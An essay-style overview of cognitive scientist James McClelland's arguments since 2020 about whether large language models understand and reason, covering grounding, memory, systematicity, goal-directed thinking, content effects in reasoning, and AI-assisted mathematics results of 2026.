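# James McClelland on whether large language models understand and reason

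## 2020: shared principles with the brain, but no situations and no lasting memory

James L. (Jay) McClelland is a cognitive scientist at Stanford University who has spent about fifty years building neural network models of human perception, language, memory and mathematical thinking. A neural network is a program in which many simple units pass numbers to one another across weighted connections. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text, and are based partly on work that McClelland helped start. Since 2020 he has argued in papers, talks and a book that these models share principles with the brain but still lack parts of human intelligence.

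The principles date from his collaboration with the psychologist David Rumelhart, which began in the 1970s, and with Geoffrey Hinton, who joined them in the early 1980s. According to Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine* (2024), a profile of McClelland, the prevailing view at the time came from Noam Chomsky and Jerry Fodor, who held that the mind processes language by manipulating symbols under explicit rules. The group's two-volume *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986) offered an alternative, usually shortened to PDP. In a PDP network no unit holds a rule. Knowledge lies in the strengths of the connections, and a word or an idea is a pattern of activity across many units. McClelland's term for what follows is emergence: structured, intelligent behaviour arises from large numbers of simple interacting units. (Some AI researchers use the same word for abilities that appear suddenly as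 models grow, which is a narrower claim and a different one.)

In *Why are humans still smarter than machines?*, McClelland (2021) reminded an audience in Paris that the 1986 volumes opened by asking why people are smarter than machines. He was still asking the question in *Are People Still Smarter than Machines?* (McClelland, 2025), a talk he gave while he was a consulting research scientist at Google DeepMind.

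McClelland's main statement on language models from this period is *Extending Machine Language Models toward Human-Level Language Understanding* (2020), written with Felix Hill of DeepMind, Maja Rudolph of Bosch, Jason Baldridge of Google Research and Hinrich Schütze of LMU Munich. They asked what had made recent language systems work and what held them back. *PNAS* published the article later that year as *Placing Language in an Integrated Understanding System*.

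### Learning by prediction

A language model is a network that learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a stretch of text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure compares those probabilities with the token that came next, then slightly adjusts each connection weight in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Over billions of repetitions, the weights come to reflect the regularities of the text, though nobody supplies a grammar.

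The cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman had tried this around 1990 on toy sentences such as *man eats bread*. His small network's internal patterns separated nouns from verbs, though nothing in the training labelled them. A later version handled *boy who sees girls chases dogs*, where *chases* has to agree with the distant *boy* rather than the nearby *girls*. For years it looked as if the method would never work on real text. Better word representations, far larger text collections and a new mechanism called attention then helped networks of the same general kind take over the field. Researchers could reconstruct a sentence's syntactic structure from the internal vectors of BERT, a Google model trained to restore missing words. McClelland and colleagues saw this as emergence, since no one had built syntax into the model. They added that BERT's sensitivity to grammar was imperfect and only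 partly understood.

### Attention as mutual constraint satisfaction

In 2020, McClelland and his coauthors also credited attention. Rumelhart had argued in 1977 that all the parts of an interpretation influence one another until they fit together, an idea the PDP group called mutual constraint satisfaction. He demonstrated it by pasting the same scrap of handwriting into two sentences. Readers see *went* in the sentence about Jack and Jill going up a hill, and *event* in the one about the pole vault. The letters limit which word readers can see, but the word and the sentence also affect how they read the letters.

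Attention gives a network a way to do something similar. In *John hit the ball with the bat*, the last word could name an animal or a club. From *bat* the network computes a vector called a query and compares it with the vector of each context word, which yields a similarity score $s_j$ for word $j$. It turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

$$w_j = \frac{e^{g s_j}}{\sum_k e^{g s_k}}$$

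Here $g$ is a scale factor and the sum runs over all the words in the context. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *hit* scores 2, *with* scores 1 and *ball* scores 0, and that $g = 1$. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network multiplies each context vector by its weight and adds the results. *Bat* therefore receives a mixture that is about two-thirds *hit*, enough to favour the "club" meaning. A larger $g$ gives the highest-scoring word more of the weight, so at $g = 2$ the weight on *hit* rises to 0.87.

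In BERT, every word does this to every other word in several stages, and the partly settled meanings from each stage constrain one another in the next. McClelland and his 2020 co-authors regarded this as mutual constraint satisfaction of the sort Rumelhart had envisioned. That description fits BERT better than it fits the models that came to dominate. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, and most chatbots since then process text from left to right. In *the bat flew off*, such a model computes its vector for *bat* before *flew* arrives and does not revise it, so only later positions can combine the two words. In Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *The Emergent Mind*, a podcast interview about his 2025 book, McClelland later listed two-way interaction among the things that brains have and current AI systems do not.

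### What counts as understanding

To identify what language models lacked, McClelland and his coauthors proposed that people understand situations and use language as one source of evidence about them. A situation is a collection of entities with their properties, their relations and the ways these change. Examples include a cat on a mat and a court striking down a law. Understanding a situation means building an internal representation of the objects involved, how they relate and interact, and what results.

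A reader learns that John spread jam on bread, and then that someone had dipped the knife in poison. The reader concludes that John used this knife, that poison is now on the bread, and that John may die if he eats it, none of which is in the text. These conclusions are about the knife and the bread, and a silent film could have prompted the same ones.

Psychologists had evidence that people build such representations. In experiments by John Bransford and colleagues, people heard that two frogs rested beside a floating log and a fish swam under *it*. The listeners later rejected a version in which the fish swam under *them*, because that describes a different scene. When the frogs had been sitting *on* the log, both versions described the same scene, and people accepted the wrong wording as the one they had heard. Eye movements also provide evidence. People look at a full wine glass when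 they hear *the man will drink* and at an empty beer glass when they hear *the man drank*.

McClelland and colleagues call the representation of a situation a construal, which may be incomplete or inaccurate and depends on the culture and purposes of whoever forms it. By this definition, understanding therefore comes in degrees. A system that gets some of the objects right and loses track of others partly understands the situation, so the question about a language model is how much of the situation it represents and how reliably.

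### The grounding gap

Most language models in 2020 learned only from text. McClelland and his co-authors saw this as the central limitation, because the models had no grounding, meaning no connection between words and perception, action or the situations that words describe. They cited a weakness that OpenAI's own researchers had reported in the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which was that the model had trouble with "common sense physics", such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge. *Word meaning in minds and machines* (2020) makes a similar criticism of GPT-3 and adds that people choose words to express goals and desires, whereas GPT-3 predicts the next word whatever the task.

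Within a year, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) directly tested whether text alone can yield representations of situations. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, they took two text-trained models, BART and T5, and trained them further on text from two miniature worlds. One had beakers of coloured liquid that people drain, pour and mix. The other was a text adventure with keys, chests and doors. They then froze each model and trained a simple classifier to predict from its internal vectors which facts held at that point in the story. The classifier could show, for example, whether the vectors encode that a chest is empty after the player takes the key from it, even though no sentence says so.

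The classifier could often recover the facts from the vectors. In the adventure world it got every fact right for 95% of entities with BART and 97% with T5, against at most 82% for baselines without a pretrained model. The beakers were harder, with about 75% for both models and at most 65% for the baselines. The classifier got the whole scene right much less often, at 49% with BART and 54% with T5 in the adventure world, and only 8% and 14% with the beakers. When Li and colleagues altered the vectors, the text the models then produced changed in predictable ways, so the information had some effect on what they wrote.

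By the 2020 standard, this is understanding, though patchy, and it came from text. The result does not refute McClelland and his co-authors, who had written only that training on text alone limits models on tasks that depend on situations, not that it leaves them with no understanding. But it does remove the simplest argument for grounding, that a network trained only on words can represent only words. *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, a later reply to critics, goes further and argues that LLMs can serve as plausible models of how humans understand language, despite their lack of grounding.

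### The memory gap

The other limitation concerned what the model retains once text is no longer in its input. OpenAI's researchers had given GPT-3 definitions of invented words and asked it to use each in a sentence. Told that a "Gigamuru" is a Japanese musical instrument, the model wrote a sentence about an uncle's gift that the speaker loves to play at home. All five of its sentences were at least plausible, and the researchers had discarded none. With only five sentences, this was more a demonstration than an experiment, but the ability is real. It is an example of in-context learning, in which a model uses information in its current input without any change to its weights.

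McClelland and colleagues called this impressive but noted that the word is permanently lost once the context resets. McClelland had already separated two parts of the problem in a draft for the same project, *A computational cognitive neuroscience perspective on word meaning in context* (McClelland, 2018). A reader who meets "a cute little wompamuck hiding behind a tree" must first infer what a wompamuck probably is, then integrate the result into lasting knowledge. GPT-3 could make the inference but, like a patient without a hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, it could not turn the result into lasting knowledge.

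The comparison comes from a theory that McClelland had helped to devise 25 years earlier. In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) set out to explain a strange pattern in amnesia. After surgeons removed large parts of the hippocampal system from the patient known as HM, he could no longer form memories of new events, and he had lost his memories of the preceding weeks and months. His intellect and older memories survived. In some severe cases of such damage, the lost period stretches back 15 years or more. This pattern raises the question of why a brain would keep a memory in one place for years and only slowly establish it somewhere else.

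Their answer came from the behaviour of artificial networks. A network discovers the structure in a body of experience if it changes its weights a little at a time, with many different items interleaved. If it makes large changes to learn one new item at once, it can lose what it has already learned, a failure called catastrophic interference. A brain that needs both general knowledge and memory for single events therefore benefits from two systems. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns slowly. The hippocampus stores individual episodes quickly and replays them, so that the neocortex can learn them gradually, interleaved with other experiences. *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016), an update McClelland wrote with two DeepMind researchers, illustrates the need with an animal that meets a lion at a watering hole. The animal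 needs to learn to avoid the place after one encounter without disrupting its knowledge of harmless animals.

The training of a language model resembles the slow half of this arrangement. In 2020, McClelland and his co-authors saw nothing in the models that resembled the fast half, and they suspected that its absence also explained a known failure to generalise. If a network sees a new word many times but always in the same context, the training statistics imply that the word belongs only in that context, and the network learns this. They suggested that adding a hippocampus-like store to a model like GPT-3 might let it use a word in a wide range of contexts after seeing it once, and left the idea for others to test.

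Engineering has since narrowed some of the gap. Models now accept far longer contexts, and developers attach searchable stores of earlier conversations. An ordinary chat still does not change the model's weights. In experiments in 2025 and 2026, McClelland and his co-authors returned to the difference between retrieving and learning.

### A system with four parts

As a remedy, McClelland and his coauthors sketched a system that would learn from pictures paired with descriptions, grouped into episodes and then into stories. An object subsystem would process the picture and a language subsystem the words. Each would learn to fill in missing pieces, as BERT does, but could also attend to the other, so that a picture of a baseball bat could settle the meaning of the word "bat". A context subsystem would keep compressed records of earlier pairs in the same episode. A memory subsystem, modelled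 on the hippocampus and surrounding regions, would store a compressed snapshot of the whole system after each pair, and any part of a later input could retrieve it.

Their example was the numbat, a small Australian marsupial. A person sees one, hears its name and learns that it eats termites. The memory binds the sight, name and fact together after this single encounter. When the person sees another numbat months later, the image acts as a query that retrieves the name and the fact. They also mentioned a counterpart of the frontal lobes that would direct the other parts according to the task, but left it for later work. McClelland took up goal-directed control in 2022.

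The proposal came without a working model. The field did move in the direction it suggested, since leading models now take images as well as text and operate software as agents. But McClelland and his coauthors expected an understanding of abstract language to build on a foundation of concrete situations, whereas developers first produced models that handled law, programming and philosophy from text, and added image input later. Whatever images contribute, a great deal of competent language use did not require them.

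McClelland and his coauthors also remarked in passing that gains from still more text "may be diminishing". OpenAI's researchers held a similar view, predicting in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that scaling up pure text prediction would probably hit limits. As a forecast of what language models would achieve, this was wrong. The models have improved enormously since GPT-3 and can now answer the question about the cheese. In the abstract for his 2025 talk, McClelland grants that some AI systems have exceeded human capabilities. It is harder to judge whether text prediction alone would have stalled, because developers also adopted the remedies that the GPT-3 researchers had listed, including reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on human preferences and images. McClelland and his coauthors also said that models need vastly more language than people do, and that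 claim has held up better. In a 2024 interview with Stanford HAI, McClelland put the ratio at roughly 100,000 to one.

### The simulated room and the argument over compositionality

In 2020 the evidence that seeing and acting help a network learn came from a much smaller system, which McClelland had worked on at DeepMind. *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated agent in a virtual room. The agent received raw pixels from its own point of view and short instructions such as *put the pencil on the bed*, and was rewarded for carrying them out. It had no built-in notion of an object. It learned to lift all 20 objects in a set but practised placing only 10 of them. When told to place the other 10, it succeeded more than 90% of the time without further training.

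The result addressed an objection that Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn raised in 1988. They argued that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can understand *John loves Mary* can also understand *Mary loves John*. They concluded that the mind must be designed to build complex thoughts from reusable parts according to rules, and that neural networks, which lack such a design, could not explain systematicity. Neural networks at the time did fail tests of this kind, and critics were still reporting failures in 2020.

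McClelland and colleagues replied that the most successful language models were the ones that did not have compositionality built in, and that situations are themselves compositional. If John picks an apple and gives it to Mary, the event involves a few participants and leaves most of the world unchanged. A network that learns to represent events will pick up reusable parts because the events have them. They also thought that Fodor and Pylyshyn had asked for too much, since compositionality in language is approximate and a matter of degree.

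The agent's results support this reply up to a point, since placing an unpractised object requires recombining a known verb with a known noun. But the 90% accuracy depended on extensive training. In a smaller version, where the agent practised placing three objects and was then tested on seven others, accuracy fell to 63%. An equivalent agent that saw a flat grid from above reached 40%, or 60% when its view was centred on itself. So a first-person perspective seems to have helped more than three-dimensional realism did. Hill and colleagues also acknowledge that lifting in their room hardly depends on an object's shape, which makes the skill easier to transfer than it would be in a kitchen. Every agent in the study could see and act, so the study doesn't compare them with a learner that has only text.

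Negation gave the agent the most trouble. After training on instructions like *find something that is not a box* with only six different objects, it scored 40% on new objects, which is worse than chance, and tended to go to the object it should have avoided. With 100 training objects it reached 78%, which is real progress but still far from the guarantee that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. One would also expect the appeal to situations to help least with negation, because a room contains boxes and pencils but nothing that corresponds to *not*.

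McClelland's answer for cases like this was that people are not born systematic either. In *Are People Still Smarter than Machines?*, a short 2021 paper for a cognitive science conference, he credits BERT and GPT-3 with abilities that machines had previously struggled to capture, but says "we still have a long way to go". Critics such as the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake had reached the same conclusion, and attributed the human advantage largely to built-in biases and start-up knowledge. McClelland attributed it to culture: counting systems, logic, programming languages, and the teaching and explanation that pass them on. He applied the point to Fodor in *Neural Networks and the Emergence of Cognition*, an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast the same year. He suggested that a person steeped in formal thinking will come to see systematic thought as the essence of the human mind, when people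 invented it and each generation has to learn it.

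## 2022: models need schooling and explicit goals to reason like scientists

If people learn systematic thinking from their culture, a neural network might be able to learn it the same way. McClelland developed this idea in *Capturing advanced human cognitive abilities with deep neural networks* (2022), a short essay for the 25th anniversary of the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. People were debating whether AI systems were close to true intelligence or were mindless statistical machines. McClelland called a yes-or-no verdict "unhelpful" and asked whether such systems would ever have the abilities behind the achievements of pioneering scientists and mathematicians.

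McClelland's examples of people who recognised a problem and then organised a long effort to solve it were Newton, Darwin and his old collaborator Rumelhart. Newton suspected that gravity explained both a falling apple and the orbits of small bodies around larger ones. Darwin realised that the traits of organisms might have evolved, but other people's explanations did not satisfy him. Rumelhart saw that neural networks would stay badly limited until someone found a way to train them on arbitrary nonlinear computations. He then worked out backpropagation, which is still used to train language models. McClelland wrote that such achievements were "certainly beyond the reach" of the systems of 2022, whose human designers had to recognise the problems and organise the work of solving them. He still proposed them as a long-term goal, because people use the same abilities on a smaller scale whenever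 they reason explicitly.

He expected neural networks to capture the intuitive side of this kind of thinking, but he thought they would need schooling and explicit goals as well as the human-like memory and additional kinds of input he had proposed in 2020.

### What there is to learn in mathematics

McClelland starts from the premise that people can use logic, mathematics and computer science only after immersion in an educational system that teaches them. In his 2021 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he called mathematics a set of tools for exploring "idealized worlds". If two sides of one triangle and the angle between them match those of another, the triangles are congruent. McClelland considers that a fact about triangles and the notation only a way of writing it down. He thinks the same of whole numbers, which let a shepherd who sent out 23 sheep know that one is missing. He said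 cognitive scientists once thought the natural numbers were innate, but almost all now accept that these numbers are a cultural construction.

He also suspects that training in formal thinking changes a person's intuitions. As evidence, he cited a dissertation by the psychologist Lila Gleitman, who found that linguists and ordinary people have very different intuitions about what a phrase must mean. Another possible explanation is that people who already think that way become linguists.

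This view of mathematics affects what a network would have to study. Fodor and Pylyshyn had described systematic thought as manipulating expressions according to rules. McClelland replied that real mathematical arguments, even in textbooks, mix prose, diagrams and formulas, and involve reasoning about objects. He illustrated this with the psychologist Roger Shepard's proof of the Pythagorean theorem.

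Take a right-angled triangle with short sides $a$ and $b$ and a long side $c$, and make four copies. Place them inside a square whose sides are $a + b$ long. In one arrangement the copies pair up into two rectangles, and the uncovered space consists of two squares with areas $a^2$ and $b^2$. Now slide the triangles so that one sits in each corner of the big square. The uncovered space becomes a single four-sided figure, and every side of it has length $c$. The figure looks the same after a quarter turn, so it is a square, with area $c^2$. Sliding the triangles around without overlap cannot change how much space they leave uncovered, so

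$$a^2 + b^2 = c^2.$$

If the triangles' shorter sides are 3 and 4, for example, the big square has an area of 49 and the four triangles cover 24. The remaining 25 is $9 + 16$ in the first arrangement and $5 \times 5$ in the second. Shepard ends with "Q.E.D.", although he has asked the reader to imagine moving shapes and relied on two general principles about what stays the same when they move.

McClelland concluded that networks need exposure to arguments like this one, and that it might help if they could also see and manipulate diagrams. He thought the exposure was already helping. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), Aitor Lewkowycz and colleagues at Google had just described Minerva, a large language model they had trained further on scientific articles and web pages containing mathematics. Minerva solved about half of the problems in MATH, a collection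 of competition problems for school students, when the researchers took its most common answer over many attempts. It also answered nearly a third of more than 200 undergraduate problems in science and economics. McClelland credited such models with "a new level of success", but noted that they still had difficulty assembling an argument over a series of steps.

### Explicit goal-directed thinking

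McClelland proposed to remedy that weakness with explicit goal-directed thinking. The system would represent a goal and its constraints, work out how far the current state is from the goal, organise its activity to close the distance, and try again when an attempt fails. He saw the beginnings of this thinking in children who bake cookies with other people or build a toy ice cream parlour out of Lego. Solving a hard mathematical problem extends the same activity, with intermediate results as subgoals.

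McClelland used a puzzle called two-not-touch to illustrate goals and constraints. The solver gets a grid divided into irregular regions. The goal is to place two x's in every row, column and region, and the constraint is that no two x's may be adjacent, even diagonally.

If a region is a strip of three cells, its two x's must go at the ends, because otherwise they would be side by side. Many people see this immediately and work out the reason afterwards. If another region lies entirely within one column, it must contain both of the x's that the column can hold, so the column's cells outside the region must be empty. A solver can turn this into a general rule for any region confined to a single column. The rule also suggests the subgoal of finding every cell that cannot hold an x and marking it with a dot. None of this is in the instructions, and someone who discovers it can explain it to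 someone else in a sentence.

McClelland argued that networks might learn to think this way if people engaged them in such activities, starting with everyday situations and moving on to logic, mathematics and science. But he suspected training would not be enough. Goal-directed behaviour in people depends on a network of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes that coordinates the rest of the brain, and he thought artificial systems might need architectures beyond the transformer to do the same. He called this a "hunch" and expected several such architectural innovations.

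### Teaching Sudoku to adults

The essay contains no data on whether schooling makes people systematic. McClelland had been collecting such data with his student Andrew Nam, and they published the results in *Systematic Human Learning and Generalization From a Brief Tutorial With Explanatory Feedback* (Nam and McClelland, 2024). They taught adults one technique from Sudoku, the puzzle in which each row, column and 3 × 3 box of a 9 × 9 grid must contain each digit from 1 to 9 once.

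The technique is called the hidden single. The participant sees, for example, a highlighted column with one green cell and has to decide which digit goes in that cell. To test the digit 1, the participant checks each of the other cells in the column. Some already contain a digit. Others share a row or a box with a 1, so they cannot hold another. If this rules out every cell but the green one, the answer is 1. Nam and McClelland also put a distractor in each puzzle, a second digit that appeared as often as the right one but could also go in another cell of the column. A participant who only counted digits would have to guess between the two.

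Nam and McClelland removed 1,714 of the 1,985 people who entered the study online because they had experience of Sudoku or showed that they could already do it. The remaining 271 worked through a tutorial that explained each step of a single puzzle but deliberately never stated the general principle. They then did 25 practice puzzles of the same narrow type, with an explanation after every mistake. In the 64 test puzzles that followed, the digits, the position of the cell and whether the puzzle used a row or a column could all change.

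Only 88 people, about a third, reliably solved the puzzles by the end of practice. Nam and McClelland estimate that 55% of these solvers were using a successful strategy by the third practice puzzle and 94% by the tenth. Changing the digits had no detectable effect on their performance. Switching from columns to rows slowed them at first, from about 20 seconds per puzzle to 24, but reduced their accuracy only slightly. Most of the others noticed that the answer was always one of two digits, then guessed between them and were right about half the time.

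Only two of nine kinds of mathematics course, high-school algebra and geometry, independently predicted how many puzzles a person solved. Together they accounted for about 15% of the variation in scores, compared with 3% for years of education. All 40 people who had taken neither course failed to learn the technique to the required standard. If each of them had had the same one-in-three chance of learning it as everyone else, the probability of all 40 failing would be less than one in a million.

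The link with schooling is real, but the study does not establish that schooling causes the skill. People who find abstract reasoning easy may be more likely to take geometry, and family background may affect both. Participants also reported their own courses, and adults who have never learned Sudoku may be unusual in other ways. Randomly assigning people to geometry lessons would provide much stronger evidence. Nam and McClelland suggest that schooling and cognitive control, the ability to manage several demands in service of a goal, reinforce each other. The courses were not sufficient, since most people who had taken at least one still failed.

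The study better supports a weaker claim, that this kind of reasoning is far from universal. That is a problem for the view that it is built into every human mind. But participants had only one short lesson, so we can't tell what the others might have learned from a longer one.

Nam and McClelland also compared their successful learners with a neural network designed for Sudoku. Trained on the same narrow range of puzzles, the network needed around 100,000 presentations, and it failed completely when the key digits were new. By McClelland's own premise, the comparison is unfair, because the adults had decades of language and schooling that the network lacked. A pretrained language model would be a closer match, though it would be hard to find one that hadn't been trained on text about Sudoku.

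### What people contributed to the mathematics of 2026

Four years after the essay, AI systems have done mathematics that very few people could do. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, and Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, calls it the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct a day later (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

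With this proof, AI has shown that it can assemble an argument over a very long series of steps, which McClelland had identified as a weakness. His larger question was about recognising a problem and organising the work, and Alpöge's role matters to the answer. In a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he set the direction. He wanted to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simpler "toy setting", and he guided the work to a situation that resembled it. From there, he says, "Claude far outpaced me". His example concerns a proof of a related theorem that depends on multiplicity, roughly how many times over a function equals zero, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. The ideas from the toy setting led Alpöge and Claude to try a chain of transformations instead of multiplicity, and Claude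 suggested a length for the chain that Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of neural networks, argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) that current AI could not have achieved the result alone. He says it depended on Lean and its library mathlib, more than two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds of people or more had written over several years. Both did matter, but McClelland had said that networks would have to learn to use human-invented tools of thought. Mathlib is one of those tools, so on his view a successful network should be expected to depend on it.

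Other results from the same autumn involved less human guidance. On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. People supplied the questions, but the model usually organised its own attempt. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) concerns the standard computer science problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a long list of three-part conditions. Most researchers had believed that the time this takes must grow exponentially with the number of variables. An internal Claude model found the core of a faster algorithm with no human input. After these results, it would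 be hard to maintain that only people can organise the effort.

People still seem to choose the problems that models work on. The Riemann hypothesis and 3-SAT were famous long before any language model existed. When Alpöge used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026, he thanked another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, for suggesting it, as Smithsonian Magazine reported in *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. In September an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that the company had taken it on after learning of a method that he and Alpöge were using on a related problem. OpenAI denied all the allegations, according to Scientific American. Both sides assume that people chose the problem.

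The nearest thing to an exception came in August 2026. Anthropic had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but made progress on a related question about the same function, raising a known lower bound from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Anthropic called the result an "unintended byproduct" of the request. Claude also offered to write it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Recognising something worth publishing in a failed attempt is a modest version of what McClelland admired in Newton and Darwin, though Darwin also had to decide for himself that there was a question to answer.

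### Practice or architecture

Part of the progress since 2022 came from a change in training. Minerva had learned to imitate written solutions. From 2024, developers also trained models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes a long attempt, a program checks the final answer, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that this raised one model's accuracy on an American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%, without any worked solutions to copy. The model's attempts grew longer, and it began to recheck its steps and abandon failing approaches, although the training did not specifically reward either behavior.

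This looks a lot like the practice McClelland had called for, with a goal, repeated attempts and a way to tell whether they worked. It supports him on the value of practice, but it did not follow the curriculum he had imagined, in which networks would begin with everyday activities and talk with other people about their goals. He had also contrasted the way people pursue goals with the objectives that programmers already set for their networks, including reward maximisation. Yet maximising reward on long problems can produce much of the self-checking he thought was missing.

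The practice also works best where checking is easy. Marcus points out that formal verification is straightforward in mathematics and difficult almost everywhere else, and Williams wonders whether a system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis could plan a wedding. In McClelland's terms, Lean partly evaluates progress towards the goal. Newton and Darwin had no comparable tool, and McClelland meant his case for goal-directed thinking to cover science as well as mathematics.

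McClelland's hunch about architecture has held up less well. DeepSeek's model was the same transformer before and after reinforcement learning, so a large improvement in multi-step reasoning did not require a new design. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the architectures of their leading models, and one of those may contain an innovation of the kind he expected. He had also said only that new architectures "may be necessary", and for a standard as high as Newton's. But no public evidence shows that models needed a counterpart of the frontal lobes to get from Minerva's school problems to the Riemann hypothesis.

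## 2022 to 2024: human-like reasoning errors, but not human-like thoughts

In 2022, McClelland helped test how logically language models reasoned and whether they made the same kinds of errors as people. He and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind first released the work as *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022). That version had no human participants. The team recruited some in 2023, adapted the tasks for them, and published the full study as *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024). Andrew Lampinen and Ishita Dasgupta led the work, and McClelland advised and contributed to the writing.

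An argument's validity depends only on its form, so a perfect logician would judge validity equally well on any topic. But people do better when the correct answer agrees with what they already believe. Psychologists call this a content effect.

### Puddles, diamonds and cards

Lampinen and colleagues tested five main models: Chinchilla, a medium and a large version of PaLM 2, Flan-PaLM 2 (the large version after training to follow instructions) and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They wrote new problems because the published ones might have been in the models' training data. In the first round, 625 people in the UK each answered three questions, one of each type. A second group of 360 people got a bonus if they solved the hardest type.

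The easiest type was natural language inference. Given "If puddles are bigger than seas", the participant chooses whether seas are then bigger or smaller than puddles. People and models were both highly accurate, and content had no detectable effect on their accuracy.

The second type was the syllogism, an argument with two premises and a conclusion. One example is "All diamonds are gems; some gems are transparent; therefore some diamonds are transparent." The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises. For a box that holds two cloudy diamonds and a clear ruby, both premises are true and the conclusion is false. Readers have to look for a case like this to reject the argument, and they have little reason to look when the conclusion is already familiar. The flaw is obvious when an argument of the same form has a false conclusion, as in "All cats are animals; some animals are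 dogs; therefore some cats are dogs."

In a well-known 1983 experiment, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. In the new study, people and all five models were more accurate when belief and logic agreed. The regressions in the preprint's appendix imply that Chinchilla was right 75% of the time when they agreed and 44% when they conflicted. Flan-PaLM 2 scored 92% and 50%, and the medium PaLM 2 scored 85% and 27%. Guessing would give 50%, so the medium PaLM 2's answers to the conflicting problems mostly followed belief. People and models also tended to miss the same syllogisms, and the models were more confident on problems that people answered quickly.

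In the third type, the Wason selection task, participants choose which cards they must turn over to check a rule. In one version, a card with a plural word must have a positive emotion on its other side, and the visible sides read *crises*, *dog*, *happiness* and *anxiety*. The answer is *crises* and *anxiety*, since only those cards could break the rule. Many people choose *crises* and *happiness*, the two that match the words of the rule. The task is easier when the rule is realistic, such as "children who are playing games must have finished their homework".

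People did no better overall than chance, which is 17% for picking two cards out of four. The slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, did better with realistic rules. Their success rate, estimated by regression, was about 38% on a typical realistic rule and 16% on an arbitrary one. The models also found realistic rules easier, though for two of the five the advantage was only marginally significant. The large models generally outscored the people.

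The models also made different mistakes from people. They chose cards that matched the words of the rule less often, and more often chose a card like *dog*, to which the rule does not apply. Some of this difference depends on how the researchers scored the models. They compared the probabilities that a model gave to each permitted answer, corrected for how likely that answer was anyway, instead of asking it to write an answer. Without the correction, the mistakes looked more human in some cases, and the large PaLM 2 scored over 75% on every kind of rule. The models still did better on realistic rules, so the direction of the effect is more secure than any particular score.

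### "Not pure logic machines"

In his 2024 interview with Stanford HAI, McClelland said that people and models are both "not pure logic machines" and bring prior knowledge and beliefs into their thinking. He gave the example of a question that people find hard when it is stated with letters: if some A are B, and all B are C, are any C A? It becomes easy when the letters are replaced with cows, Herefords and mammals. But anyone who knows that cows are mammals can answer the second version without reading the premises. Problems like the one about diamonds are better evidence because knowledge and logic give different answers.

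He then said that the research helps him convince others that human thinking is less strictly logical, and more grounded in intuitive knowledge of the kind a network gains by adjusting its connections. This is a stronger claim, because two systems can make the same mistakes for different reasons. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the models may have copied faulty inferences from human-written training text, or that people and models may both have learned to rely on belief, which usually works because most situations and sentences are believable. If the models copied human errors, they provide little evidence about what causes those errors.

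The study does weaken the argument for explaining people's content effects by two systems, a fast intuitive one and a slow logical one. Many psychologists hold this view, and some AI researchers concluded that neural networks need a separate symbolic component for logic. But when prompted to reason step by step, a strong model that had shown large content effects on the Wason task could become fairly accurate, even with arbitrary and nonsense rules. One network can therefore produce both kinds of behaviour, though this does not show that the brain does it the same way.

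Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for the cause inside the models. They averaged a model's internal vectors over the arguments it judged valid and subtracted the average over those it judged invalid. The difference is a direction that represents validity. They obtained a direction for plausibility in the same way, from statements that the model judged true or false. In two of Alibaba's Qwen models, the cosine similarity of the two directions was between 0.48 and 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. For two control concepts it was close to zero. Adding the plausibility vector while the model was judging an argument could change whether it classified the argument as valid.

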